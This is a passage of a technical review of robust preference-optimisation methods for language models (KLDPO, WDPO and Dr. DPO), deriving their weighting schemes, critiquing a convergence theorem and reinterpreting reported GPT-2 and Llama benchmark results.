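Under KL, every pair keeps some weight, and the weight grows exponentially with the loss, whereas under total variation all the weight that moves goes to the single hardest pair. Xu and colleagues apply the KL reweighting to DPO in KLDPO, which they presented at NeurIPS 2025 alongside a Wasserstein version. Their KL ball surrounds the distribution of whole preference pairs, and a single radius limits every kind of shift.

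### From the radius to the weights

For $n$ pairs with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, the inner maximisation is

$$\max_q \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \log(n q_i) \le \rho, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^n q_i = 1.$$

The first constraint is the KL ball, since each pair's nominal weight is $1/n$. The Lagrangian replaces each constraint with a term that has its own multiplier:

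$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i + \tau\Big(\rho - \sum_i q_i \log(n q_i)\Big) + \mu\Big(1 - \sum_i q_i\Big).$$

The multiplier $\tau$ acts as a price on distance from the data. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ is zero, so $\ell_i - \tau(\log(n q_i) + 1) - \mu = 0$. Solving for $q_i$ gives $\tfrac1n \exp\big((\ell_i - \mu - \tau)/\tau\big)$. The term $\mu$ is the same for every pair and only makes the weights sum to one, which leaves

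$$q_i^\star = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)}.$$

The radius determines $\tau$. If a single pair has the highest loss and $\rho$ is below $\log n$, the worst distribution lies on the edge of the ball, and $\tau$ is the value that makes the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights exactly $\rho$. A larger radius gives a lower temperature. When $\rho$ is at least $\log n$, the ball contains the distribution with all its weight on that pair, and the worst-case loss is the highest loss.

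Substituting the weights back into the Lagrangian gives the dual, a minimisation over one number:

$$\max_{q\,:\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,1/n)\le\rho}\; \sum_i q_i\ell_i \;=\; \min_{\tau \ge 0}\left\{\tau\rho + \tau\log\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big)\right\}.$$

The second term, the log-mean-exp of the losses, is close to their mean when $\tau$ is large and close to their maximum when $\tau$ is small. Its gradient with respect to the policy parameters is $\sum_i q_i^\star \nabla \ell_i$, so code that minimises this term applies the worst-case weights without computing them separately.

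In the batch with losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 2.0, the exponentials at $\tau = 1$ are 1.11, 1.49, 2.01 and 7.39, which sum to 12.0. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.09, 0.12, 0.17 and 0.62, so the weighted loss is about 1.41, compared with a plain average of 0.8.

| Temperature | Weights of pairs 1 to 4 | Weighted loss | Matching radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21, 0.23, 0.24, 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
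| 2 | 0.16, 0.19, 0.22, 0.42 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.09, 0.12, 0.17, 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.88 | 1.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.39 |

For the DPO loss, $e^{\ell/\tau}$ is the probability the policy assigns to the recorded label, raised to the power $-1/\tau$. At $\tau = 1$, a pair's weight is inversely proportional to this probability. With these weights, the loss is about 61 times as sensitive to the margin of pair 4 as to that of pair 1, up from nine times under ordinary DPO.

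### The published algorithm

KLDPO computes the DPO loss of every pair and weights each pair in proportion to $\exp\big((\ell_i - \bar\ell)/\tau\big)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss. It then adds up the weighted losses and takes a gradient step. The algorithm departs from the objective in its treatment of $\tau$, which the developer sets by hand instead of solving for it from $\rho$. With $\tau$ fixed, the inner problem becomes

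$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell(z;\theta)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P),$$

which penalises distance from the data but sets no limit on it. The radius that matches a fixed $\tau$ therefore changes during training. At the first step every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, so the weights are equal and the radius is zero at any temperature. It grows as the losses spread out, and it can shrink again. If training halved all four losses in the example, $\tau = 1$ would give the weights that $\tau = 2$ gives now, and the matching radius would fall from 0.31 to 0.08. For small radii, the radius is roughly the variance of the losses divided by $2\tau^2$.

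Solving for $\tau$ would take very little compute. The KL divergence of the weights falls steadily as $\tau$ rises, so a few rounds of bisection on the batch losses would find the temperature for any chosen radius. For the four pairs, $\rho = 0.1$ gives $\tau \approx 1.76$.

Subtracting the mean loss has no effect once the weights are normalised, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, $e^{-\bar\ell/\tau}$. The mean comes from the proof, where Xu and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to bound the normalising constant by the mean loss. Subtracting it would matter only if the code did so instead of normalising. In the example, the weights would then sum to 1.35 at $\tau = 1$ and to 3.13 at $\tau = 0.5$, so lowering the temperature would also enlarge the gradient.

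It is not entirely clear from the appendix which version they ran. When several processors share a batch, each holds only a few pairs, so Xu and colleagues collect the losses from all the processors before computing the weights. They say this gives a less noisy mean. With normalised weights, however, the mean is irrelevant, and collecting the losses is useful because the sum in the denominator then covers the whole batch.

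The pseudocode also doesn't specify whether the gradient treats the weights as constants, as the robust objective requires. If automatic differentiation passes through them as well, each pair's coefficient becomes

$$q_i^\star\Big(1 + \frac{\ell_i - \sum_j q_j^\star \ell_j}{\tau}\Big).$$

For pair 1 at $\tau = 1$ this is about −0.03, so the update would push up the loss of a pair that the policy already ranks correctly. Implementers can avoid this by blocking gradients through the weights or minimising the log-mean-exp directly.

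The pseudocode weights the whole dataset at once, but the experiments use batches of 64 pairs for GPT-2 and 128 for Llama models, so a pair's weight depends on the rest of its batch. Pair 3 has a weight of 0.17 with pair 4 in its batch, but if another pair with a loss of 0.4 replaced pair 4, pair 3's weight would be 0.33. As with total variation, computing the weights within batches spreads the extra weight over more pairs.

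### What a temperature of 0.005 does

Xu and colleagues use temperatures of 0.5 to 1 for GPT-2 in one experiment, 0.05 and 0.1 for a Llama model with one billion parameters, and 0.005 or 0.01 for larger Llama models. At $\tau = 0.005$, a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much weight. If the hardest pair in a batch of 128 has a loss 0.05 higher than all the others, it gets more than 99% of the weight. Training then depends mostly on the hardest pair, or the few hardest, in each batch.

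How soon such gaps appear depends on $\beta$, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.1 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for the Llama models. The margin is $\beta$ times a difference $h$ between two log-probability ratios, one for each answer. Near a margin of zero, the loss changes by half as much as the margin, so the ratio of two pairs' weights is roughly

$$\exp\left(\frac{\beta\,\Delta h}{2\tau}\right),$$

where $\Delta h$ is the gap between their values of $h$. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.005$, the exponent is simply $\Delta h$. A loss gap of 0.05 requires $\Delta h = 10$, which sounds large, but log-probabilities add up over tokens and the answers in these experiments run to 1,024 tokens. An average difference of 0.01 per token is enough at that length. This may also tilt the weights towards pairs with long answers, whose values of $h$ have more room to vary.

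For GPT-2 with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, the exponent is $\Delta h/20$. The Llama setting has a temperature 200 times lower, but its exponent is only 20 times as steep in log-probabilities. A temperature that works for one training run therefore cannot be carried over to another with a different $\beta$.

### The estimation theorem

Xu and colleagues also prove how close a robust policy fitted to $n$ pairs comes to the one that unlimited data would give. They assume a log-linear policy with $d$ fixed features and parameters of length at most $B$. Let $\theta_\rho$ minimise the worst-case loss over the KL ball around the true population, and let $\hat\theta_\rho$ minimise it over the ball around the dataset. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

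$$\|\hat\theta_\rho - \theta_\rho\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\tau_{\max}}{\gamma\, c}\sqrt{\frac{8\, e^{L/\tau_{\min}}\log(2/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \beta^2\,\sigma(4\beta B)\,\sigma(-4\beta B).$$

Here $L$ is the highest possible loss, $\tau_{\min}$ and $\tau_{\max}$ bound the temperature that solves the dual, and $c$ measures how well the data cover the features. The left side is a squared distance, so the parameter error itself shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$. The theorem for the Wasserstein version has the same rate, with $L$ in place of $\tau_{\max}e^{L/(2\tau_{\min})}$. For plain DPO the error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$.

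On these bounds, halving the error takes 16 times as many pairs for the robust methods and four times as many for plain DPO. The difference comes from the proofs. For plain DPO, the gradient of the loss is an average over the data, so a bound on its sampling error directly gives a bound on the parameter error. The worst distribution in a ball changes with the data, so Xu and colleagues instead bound the error in the loss, which shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the minimum, so taking the square root gives a parameter error of $n^{-1/4}$. This is only an upper limit, so the theorem does not show that KLDPO needs 16 times the data in practice. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible, and later work on robust policy updates improves the rate.

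The coverage assumption is demanding because it must hold for every distribution in the ball. Under each one, the two answers in a pair must differ along every direction in feature space, by an average squared amount of at least $c$. If no pair contrasts a formal answer with a casual one, the data cannot determine how much people care about tone. Suppose one pair in a hundred contains this contrast. A distribution that drops those pairs and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL divergence of $-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$ from the data, so any ball with a larger radius contains it and the assumption fails. In general, the contrast must appear in more than a fraction $1 - e^{-\rho}$ of the pairs. At the radius of 0.31 that matches $\tau = 1$ in the example, this is 27%. Xu and colleagues call the assumption "moderately restrictive". Developers therefore have a reason to collect varied answer pairs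 before increasing the radius.

The exponential constant makes the bound useless at low temperatures. The highest possible loss, $L$, is at least $\log 2$, because one of the two labels always has a probability of one half or less. At $\tau = 0.005$, $e^{L/\tau}$ is therefore at least $10^{60}$, and no dataset could be large enough to offset it. Even at $\tau = 1$, with ten features, the best possible coverage, $\beta = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, the dataset needs about five million pairs before the 95% bound improves on the trivial limit set by $B$. The theorem also applies to the exact minimiser for a fixed radius, which training with a fixed temperature does not compute.

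The proof needs two corrections. It bounds the sampling error for a $\theta$ chosen in advance, then applies the bound to the $\hat\theta_\rho$ fitted to the same data. The usual fix is to use a bound that holds for all $\theta$ at once, which would add a factor that grows with $d$. The proof also uses Hoeffding's inequality without squaring the range of the exponentials, so the constant should be $e^{2L/\tau_{\min}}$. With both corrections, the rate is still $n^{-1/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

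### A minority group or a wrong label

Suppose that 5% of the comparisons for the cooking assistant come from people who write their prompts in German. The policy has mostly learned from English prompts, so the German pairs have a loss of 1.5 and the others a loss of 0.2. At $\tau = 1$, the German pairs' share of the weight rises from 5% to 16%. The prompt's language shows which cooks want grams, so the policy can learn their preference while still using cups for Americans. As the German pairs' loss falls, their extra weight disappears. KLDPO works well in cases like this, where a group has high losses because ordinary training has neglected it.

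Now suppose that all the prompts look alike, and 95% of annotators choose the recipe in cups while 5% choose grams. A policy trained with ordinary DPO gives cups a probability of 95%, so each grams label has a loss of 3.0. At $\tau = 1$, the grams pairs then have half the total weight, and the robust objective reaches its minimum when the probability of cups is 81%. If $\eta$ is the share who choose cups, the probability $p$ at the minimum satisfies

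$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

If German cooks chose grams, this is a reasonable hedge before the firm opens in Germany, because their loss falls from 3.0 to 1.7 while the Americans' loss rises from 0.05 to 0.21. But lower temperatures only bring the probability closer to one half, never below it, so the policy never comes to favour grams. If the grams labels were misclicks, the right probability is close to 100%, and robust training has moved the policy further from it. These errors follow no pattern a policy could learn, so unless the policy memorises them, their loss stays high and they keep their extra weight until the end of training.

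The formula also suggests a simpler alternative to KLDPO, which is ordinary DPO with a higher $\beta$. If the policy can fit each prompt separately and the data represent the whole population, KLDPO produces the same policy as ordinary DPO with $\beta$ multiplied by $(1+\tau)/\tau$. This factor is 2 at $\tau = 1$ and 201 at $\tau = 0.005$. Real training uses limited data and stops early, so the two methods will differ, but a fair test of KLDPO should include this alternative. Xu and colleagues keep $\beta$ the same for all methods within each experiment.

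Exponential weights are known to be sensitive to wrong labels. At $\tau = 1$, KLDPO on the full dataset has the same minimiser as the average of $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin. AdaBoost, a classification method that often does badly when some labels are wrong, minimises the same loss. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, treat wrongly ordered pairs as the main danger and therefore reduce the weight of pairs with high losses. A developer who doesn't know whether the high-loss pairs are mislabelled could ask annotators to relabel a sample of the pairs with the highest weights.

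## WDPO: a Wasserstein ball, and the experiments on both methods

KLDPO reweights the recorded pairs without changing their contents. WDPO, the other method that Xu and colleagues propose, puts a Wasserstein ball around the same dataset. Its worst-case distribution keeps each pair's weight at $1/n$ but moves the pair's contents to a nearby point where the loss is higher.

### Moving pairs at a price

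The ball limits the average cost of these moves. For a Wasserstein distance of order $p$, the average of $d(z,z_i)^p$ can be at most $\rho^p$, where $z_i$ is a recorded pair and $z$ is the point it moves to. All the pairs draw on this one budget, so the best move for one depends on how much the others use. As in the KL derivation, a multiplier separates them. If each unit of $d^p$ costs $\lambda$, the best destination for each pair no longer depends on the rest, and the right price is the one at which the moves just use up the budget. This gives the dual:

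$$\sup_{Q\,:\,W_p(Q,\hat P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell(z;\theta)] \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\rho^p + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{z}\Big[\ell(z;\theta) - \lambda\, d(z,z_i)^p\Big]\right\}.$$

*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) states this duality for losses that grow no faster than the $p$-th power of the distance. If the loss grew faster, moving a tiny amount of probability far enough would make the worst-case loss infinite. Xu and colleagues meet the condition by assuming that the loss and the space of examples are both bounded.

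The term in square brackets is the loss at the new point minus a penalty for moving there, so a pair moves only if its loss rises by more than the penalty. For text, an exact search would have to cover every possible prompt with every possible pair of answers, for each pair at each training step. WDPO therefore uses an approximation for short moves.

### The gradient penalty

Suppose that examples are vectors, the ground cost is the ordinary distance between them and the order is 2. Let $g_i = \|\nabla_z \ell(z_i;\theta)\|$ be the slope of a pair's loss with respect to its input. (Training updates the model with a different gradient, the one with respect to $\theta$.) A short move of length $t$ in the steepest direction raises the loss by about $g_i t$ and costs $\lambda t^2$. The net gain is highest at $t = g_i/(2\lambda)$, where it equals $g_i^2/(4\lambda)$. Writing $G$ for the root-mean-square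 slope, $G^2 = \frac1n\sum_i g_i^2$, the dual adds to the average loss

$$\min_{\lambda}\left\{\lambda\rho^2 + \frac{G^2}{4\lambda}\right\} = \rho\, G, \qquad \text{at } \lambda = \frac{G}{2\rho}.$$

The robust objective is therefore approximately the DPO loss plus a penalty:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i;\theta) \;+\; \rho\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_z \ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2}.$$

At the solution, pair $i$ moves a distance $\rho g_i/G$, so the pairs with the steepest losses move furthest. For the batch with losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 2.0, suppose that moving any pair by a distance of 1 can lower its margin by 1. With $\rho = 0.1$, the moves are as follows.

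| Pair | Loss | Slope | Distance moved | Loss after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.14 |

The root-mean-square slope is 0.53, so the penalty is 0.053 and the approximate worst-case loss is 0.853, compared with an exact value of 0.854. The approximation is worse at $\rho = 1$, where it gives 1.33 and the exact value is 1.40.

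Kuhn and colleagues also derive the penalty for other orders $p$, using the average of the $q$-th power of the slope, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. At order 1, the penalty becomes the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) makes the same distinction, and for order 2 requires that the slope not change too abruptly.

For linear models the penalty can be exact at any radius. Gao and colleagues prove that with a Wasserstein distance of order 1, a logistic loss and labels that cannot change, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus $\rho\|\theta\|$. A robust linear reward model is then ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on the size of its parameters. As $\rho$ grows, the penalty shrinks all the score differences but never reverses a preference, as with KLDPO in the recipe example. Once $\rho$ exceeds half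 the length of the average feature difference between preferred and rejected answers, the best parameters are zero and the model gives every answer the same score.

### What moves when the input is text

A preference pair consists of discrete tokens and a label, so the loss can't be differentiated with respect to them. Xu and colleagues instead differentiate with respect to the output of the embedding layer, the model's first layer, which turns each token into a vector. The worst-case shift moves these vectors to points that generally correspond to no token. It changes the model's input but not the answer tokens whose probabilities the model computes. Moving the vector for "cake" slightly does not produce a new recipe request, and a sponge cake prompt written in German is far from the English one in this space.

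Choosing the embeddings also sets the ground cost, which Zhu and colleagues list among the decisions that can make a transport method fail. Models scale their embeddings differently, so the same radius isn't comparable between GPT-2 and Llama. If the code tracks gradients only through the policy, as DPO code usually does, the penalty ignores how the reference policy's probabilities would change with the input. At the first training step the policy equals the reference, so the margin and its true slope are zero for every input, but the slope computed through the policy alone generally isn't.

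The gradient penalty does not represent changes in labels. In the classification result of Gao and colleagues, the ground cost of changing a label is infinite, and they warn that the equivalence with a penalty fails if labels are uncertain. They consider fixed labels reasonable for tasks such as image recognition, where the labels are correct, but preferences can differ between populations. Xu and colleagues introduce their methods with a user who feels stressed at work and could receive a comforting reply or a practical one. The training population prefers the comforting reply and the test population prefers the practical one, which is pure label shift.

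If the distance between a pair and its label-flipped copy were finite, the worst case would be quite different. Flipping the label of a pair with margin $m$ raises its loss by $m$, so the loss rises most for the pairs whose labels the policy is most confident about. In the batch, flipping pair 1 would raise its loss from 0.1 to 2.35 and the average from 0.8 to 1.36. A gradient measures the effect of small changes, so it does not capture the effect of a flip.

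### The penalty in the code

The algorithm uses the root-mean-square slope, but the implementation for large models does not. Each processor holds only a few pairs at a time, and Xu and colleagues found that averaging over so few made the penalty noisy. They replaced the square root of the mean squared slope with the mean itself, which allows each pair to have its own loss:

$$\ell(z_i;\theta) + \rho_o\,\|\nabla_z \ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2.$$

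They justify this with the inequality $\sqrt{x} \le x$, which holds only for $x \ge 1$. In the example the mean squared slope is 0.28, so the new penalty is smaller than the old one and is not the upper bound they intended.

The derivation above gives a better justification. With the multiplier $\lambda$ held fixed, the penalty is $G^2/(4\lambda)$, which is the version in the code with $\rho_o = 1/(4\lambda)$. In practice, WDPO therefore fixes $\lambda$, much as KLDPO fixes the temperature, and the matching radius, $2\rho_o G$, varies with $G$ during training.

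This version also treats hard pairs differently from KLDPO. Let $p$ be the policy's probability for the recorded label and $s$ the slope of the margin with respect to the input. If $s$ stays fixed, the penalty multiplies the pull on a pair's margin by

$$1 + 2\rho_o s^2\, p(1-p).$$

The factor is highest at $p = 0.5$. With $\rho_o s^2 = 1$, it is 1.50 for pair 3, which the policy is undecided about, but only 1.23 for pair 4, whose label may be a misclick. KLDPO, by contrast, gives pair 4 by far the most extra weight. WDPO should therefore be less sensitive to wrong labels than KLDPO, although this calculation ignores the penalty's effect on $s$.

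WDPO takes more compute than KLDPO. Its penalty contains a gradient, and the update differentiates that penalty with respect to the model's parameters, so each step involves two gradient computations. Xu and colleagues give no timings, but they left WDPO out of their experiment with the largest model because they lacked the compute.

### A radius that shrinks as the data grow

The theorem behind the penalty holds in the limit as the radius goes to zero. Xu and colleagues use a version in which the radius is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, which makes the gap between the worst-case loss and its approximation of order $1/n$. The sampling error of an average over $n$ examples shrinks at the same rate as the radius, so the result suits a developer who worries that the dataset is a small sample from the right population.

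The shift between training and deployment need not shrink as the dataset grows. If the cooking assistant's developer goes from 10,000 American comparisons to a million, the radius in the theorem falls to a tenth of its size, but German cooks still prefer recipes in grams. Covering that shift would take a radius that stays fixed as data is added, and at a fixed radius the approximation error does not vanish. Gao and colleagues bound this error by $\rho^2$ times the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change, which is unknown for a deep network and may be very large.

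In practice, Xu and colleagues absorb the radius into the coefficient $\rho_o$, which they tune freely. This breaks the radius's link to sample size, and a developer can no longer use the theorem to work out which shifts a given coefficient covers. WDPO may still make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input, but experiments are needed to show whether this helps with new preferences.

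### GPT-2 on fear and anger

The first experiment comes closest to the shift in the theory. Xu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 classifier to score text for five emotions and used the scores for anger and fear as rewards. A second GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on the same kind of text, wrote two continuations of up to 64 tokens for each four-token prompt. The labels depended on a mixture of the two scores,

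$$r_\alpha = \alpha\, r_{\text{anger}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{fear}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$, so fear had 90% of the weight. They then evaluated the trained policies at values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. They repeated the experiment with a geometric mixture, $r_{\text{anger}}^{\alpha}\, r_{\text{fear}}^{1-\alpha}$. KLDPO used temperatures of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and WDPO used coefficients of 50, 75 and 100.

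The results appear only as curves. DPO does best near the training mixture but gets worse as the weight on anger rises, while both robust methods remain more stable and overtake it. One would expect this trade-off from robust training.

Each curve for the first mixture, however, is a straight line determined by only two numbers, because the average reward of a fixed policy is $\alpha$ times its mean anger score plus $(1-\alpha)$ times its mean fear score. If one policy scores 0.4 for anger and 0.8 for fear, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7, the first has the higher reward at $\alpha = 0.1$ (0.76 to 0.69) and the second at $\alpha = 0.9$ (0.61 to 0.44). A policy is robust here if it keeps a high anger score after training that mostly rewards fear.

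A policy could remain stable by changing very little during training. The plots do not show the model before preference training, whose line may also be flatter than DPO's. They also omit DPO with a higher $\beta$, which would hold the policy closer to its starting point. Because WDPO cannot represent flipped labels, a small change in the policy is a more natural explanation for its stability than coverage of the shift.

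### Llama on pairs of ArmoRM objectives

For the second experiment, Xu and colleagues used ArmoRM, a reward model that rates answers on 19 objectives and combines the ratings into one score. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. Two of ArmoRM's objectives, weighted equally, determined which answer was preferred. The three pairs of objectives used in training were truthfulness with complexity, helpfulness with coherence, and correctness with helpfulness. Some objective names recur because ArmoRM takes its objectives from several rating schemes.

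The tests covered helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and the overall ArmoRM score. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five, whichever pair of objectives was used for the labels. Xu and colleagues say three of the five were absent from training, but that is true only of the third pair. All five were absent from the first pair, and all but coherence were absent from the second.

The trade-off from the emotion experiment doesn't appear here. With the third training pair, the robust methods also do better on correctness and helpfulness, the two objectives that determined the labels. Robustness to a shift doesn't explain that gain, because there was no shift on those objectives. DPO may have overfitted, since all the models trained for four epochs and DPO did best after two in the leaderboard experiment, which used the same base model and prompts. The objectives also overlap a good deal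 in meaning, since a correct and coherent answer is usually a helpful one, so a shift between them is milder than one from fear to anger.

Another test trained with two ArmoRM objectives mixed at a weight of 0.5, then varied that weight from 0 to 1. KLDPO used temperatures of 1 and 5. At $\tau = 5$, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets only 2% more weight, and by the formula from the recipe example, KLDPO is equivalent to DPO with $\beta$ raised by 20%. Any clear advantage over DPO at this setting would be surprising, and repeated runs would show whether it was chance. Xu and colleagues report no error bars for any experiment, and they marked the conference checklist's question about error bars as not applicable.

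### Llama on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The third experiment uses the largest models and is the only one with results given as numbers. For each HelpSteer2 prompt, Llama instruct models with one, three and eight billion parameters wrote ten answers. The answer with the highest overall ArmoRM score became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest score became the rejected answer. Xu and colleagues then tested the trained models on the six benchmarks of Open LLM Leaderboard v2. IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, BBH collects varied reasoning problems, and MATH consists of hard competition problems. GPQA asks graduate-level science questions, MUSR tests reasoning about long stories, and the MMLU column gives scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All rows are for two epochs of training.

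| Model and method | IFEval | MATH | BBH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B, KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 1B, KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1B, WDPO, ρₒ = 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1B, WDPO, ρₒ = 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
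| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3B, WDPO, ρₒ = 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

With the 1B model, the differences are small outside IFEval. According to the appendix, WDPO outperforms KLDPO at this size, but their best averages over the six benchmarks are nearly equal (0.292 for WDPO and 0.293 for KLDPO). Across the leaderboard's 39 sub-tasks, KLDPO at $\tau = 0.05$ beats DPO on 22, ties on 3 and loses on 14. On the 3B model, WDPO scores seven points higher than DPO on IFEval, two points lower on MATH and within a point of it on the other benchmarks.

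KLDPO's gains are much bigger on the larger models, and they come mostly from two benchmarks, IFEval and MATH. These account for 0.30 of the 3B model's total gain of 0.34 across the six benchmarks, and for all of the 8B model's gain. On both, the model has to write out an answer, while on the other four the leaderboard's code compares the probabilities the model gives to a list of options. DPO may therefore have changed how the models write, for example by making their answers too long or putting the final result in a form the grader cannot read, without making them much worse at the underlying problems.

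The fall on MUSR from 0.44 to 0.34 has a different pattern. The score for solving murder mysteries barely changes, from 0.56 to 0.54, but tracking where people think objects are falls from 0.40 to 0.26, and allocating people to teams falls from 0.35 to 0.24. The team questions have three options, so 0.24 is below chance. Raising the temperature to 0.01 brings the MUSR score back only to 0.36. So large a loss on a reasoning test suggests that the method does not protect abilities in general.

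### New ability or less damage

The tables have no scores for the instruct models before this training, so it is impossible to measure what KLDPO added. The available scores suggest that KLDPO mostly avoided damage that DPO caused. After DPO, the 8B model scores 0.03 on MATH, below the 1B model's 0.08. The 8B model probably did not start out worse at mathematics than a model of the same family one-eighth its size, so DPO probably removed most of its measured ability. It solves 4% of hard algebra problems after DPO, compared with 42% after KLDPO at $\tau = 0.005$.

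Further DPO training also makes the 8B model worse. Between the second and fourth epochs, its IFEval score falls from 0.62 to 0.53. Its scores on five of the seven mathematics sub-tasks also fall, and the other two stay the same. Finally, little in the training data could improve the model's algebra, because the preference pairs rank its own answers to general prompts. Meta had also already put these models through several rounds of fine-tuning and alignment.

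KLDPO's low temperature could explain why it does less harm. It puts so much weight on the hardest pairs that training mainly corrects the policy where it has moved furthest in the wrong direction, which would keep the margins close to zero, where they started. The equivalence with a higher $\beta$ in the recipe example is consistent with this, since a 201-fold increase would leave the policy very close to the reference. Comparing the scores with those of the original instruct models would show how much ability each method preserved, and running DPO with a much higher $\beta$ would show whether KLDPO is needed to preserve it.

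The leaderboard measures how much general ability survives preference training, which is useful to know about any method, but it does not test how policies perform when preferences shift. A MATH problem has the same right answer for every group of users. The theory bounds the DPO loss on preference pairs from distributions inside the ball, which implies nothing about accuracy on algebra or murder mysteries. IFEval comes closest to testing what users want, but it too checks fixed requirements, such as a minimum number of words. A relevant test for the stressed worker who wants practical advice would label the same pairs of replies with a second population's judgements and compare the trained policies on those labels.

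## Dr. DPO: reweighting towards pairs the model already ranks correctly

Xu and colleagues designed KLDPO and WDPO for users whose preferences differ from the annotators'. Wu and colleagues instead address the problem of wrong labels in the dataset. Their method, Dr. DPO (short for "distributionally robustifying DPO"), uses the same KL ball around the preference pairs as KLDPO, but it reduces the weight of pairs with high losses.

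### From the likelihood to the loss

Let $h = -\ell$ be the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded label. Dr. DPO's inner step is

$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[h(z;\theta)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\le\rho.$$

This is KLDPO's inner problem with $h$ in place of $\ell$, so the same derivation gives weights proportional to $\exp(h_i/\beta')$. The multiplier $\beta'$ acts as a temperature, and the developer sets it by hand. Substituting the weights back gives a maximum of $\beta'\rho + \beta'\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(h/\beta')]$. Wu and colleagues drop the constant and change the sign, which turns the expression into a loss to minimise:

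$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}(\theta) = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\hat P}\left[\exp\left(\frac{h(z;\theta)}{\beta'}\right)\right].$$

Using $h$ reverses the direction of the reweighting. The distribution with the highest average log-likelihood also has the lowest average loss, so both steps of Dr. DPO reduce the loss. Dr. DPO therefore solves $\min_\theta \min_Q$, whereas DRO solves $\min_\theta \max_Q$.

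For the batch with losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 2.0, Dr. DPO at $\beta' = 1$ weights each pair in proportion to the model's probability for the recorded label, which is 0.90, 0.67, 0.50 and 0.14 respectively. Pair 4 gets 6% of the weight, compared with 62% under KLDPO.

| Method | Weights of pairs 1 to 4 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.09, 0.12, 0.17, 0.62 | 1.41 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.80 |
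| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.33, 0.29, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.41, 0.30, 0.23, 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.16, 0.01 | 0.31 |

This is a best-case reweighting, although Wu and colleagues call it worst-case throughout. They illustrate it with two pairs, one correctly labelled ($h = -0.1$) and one flipped ($h = -1.0$). At $\beta' = 0.1$, nearly all the weight goes to the correctly labelled pair, which lowers the total loss from 1.1 to 0.2.

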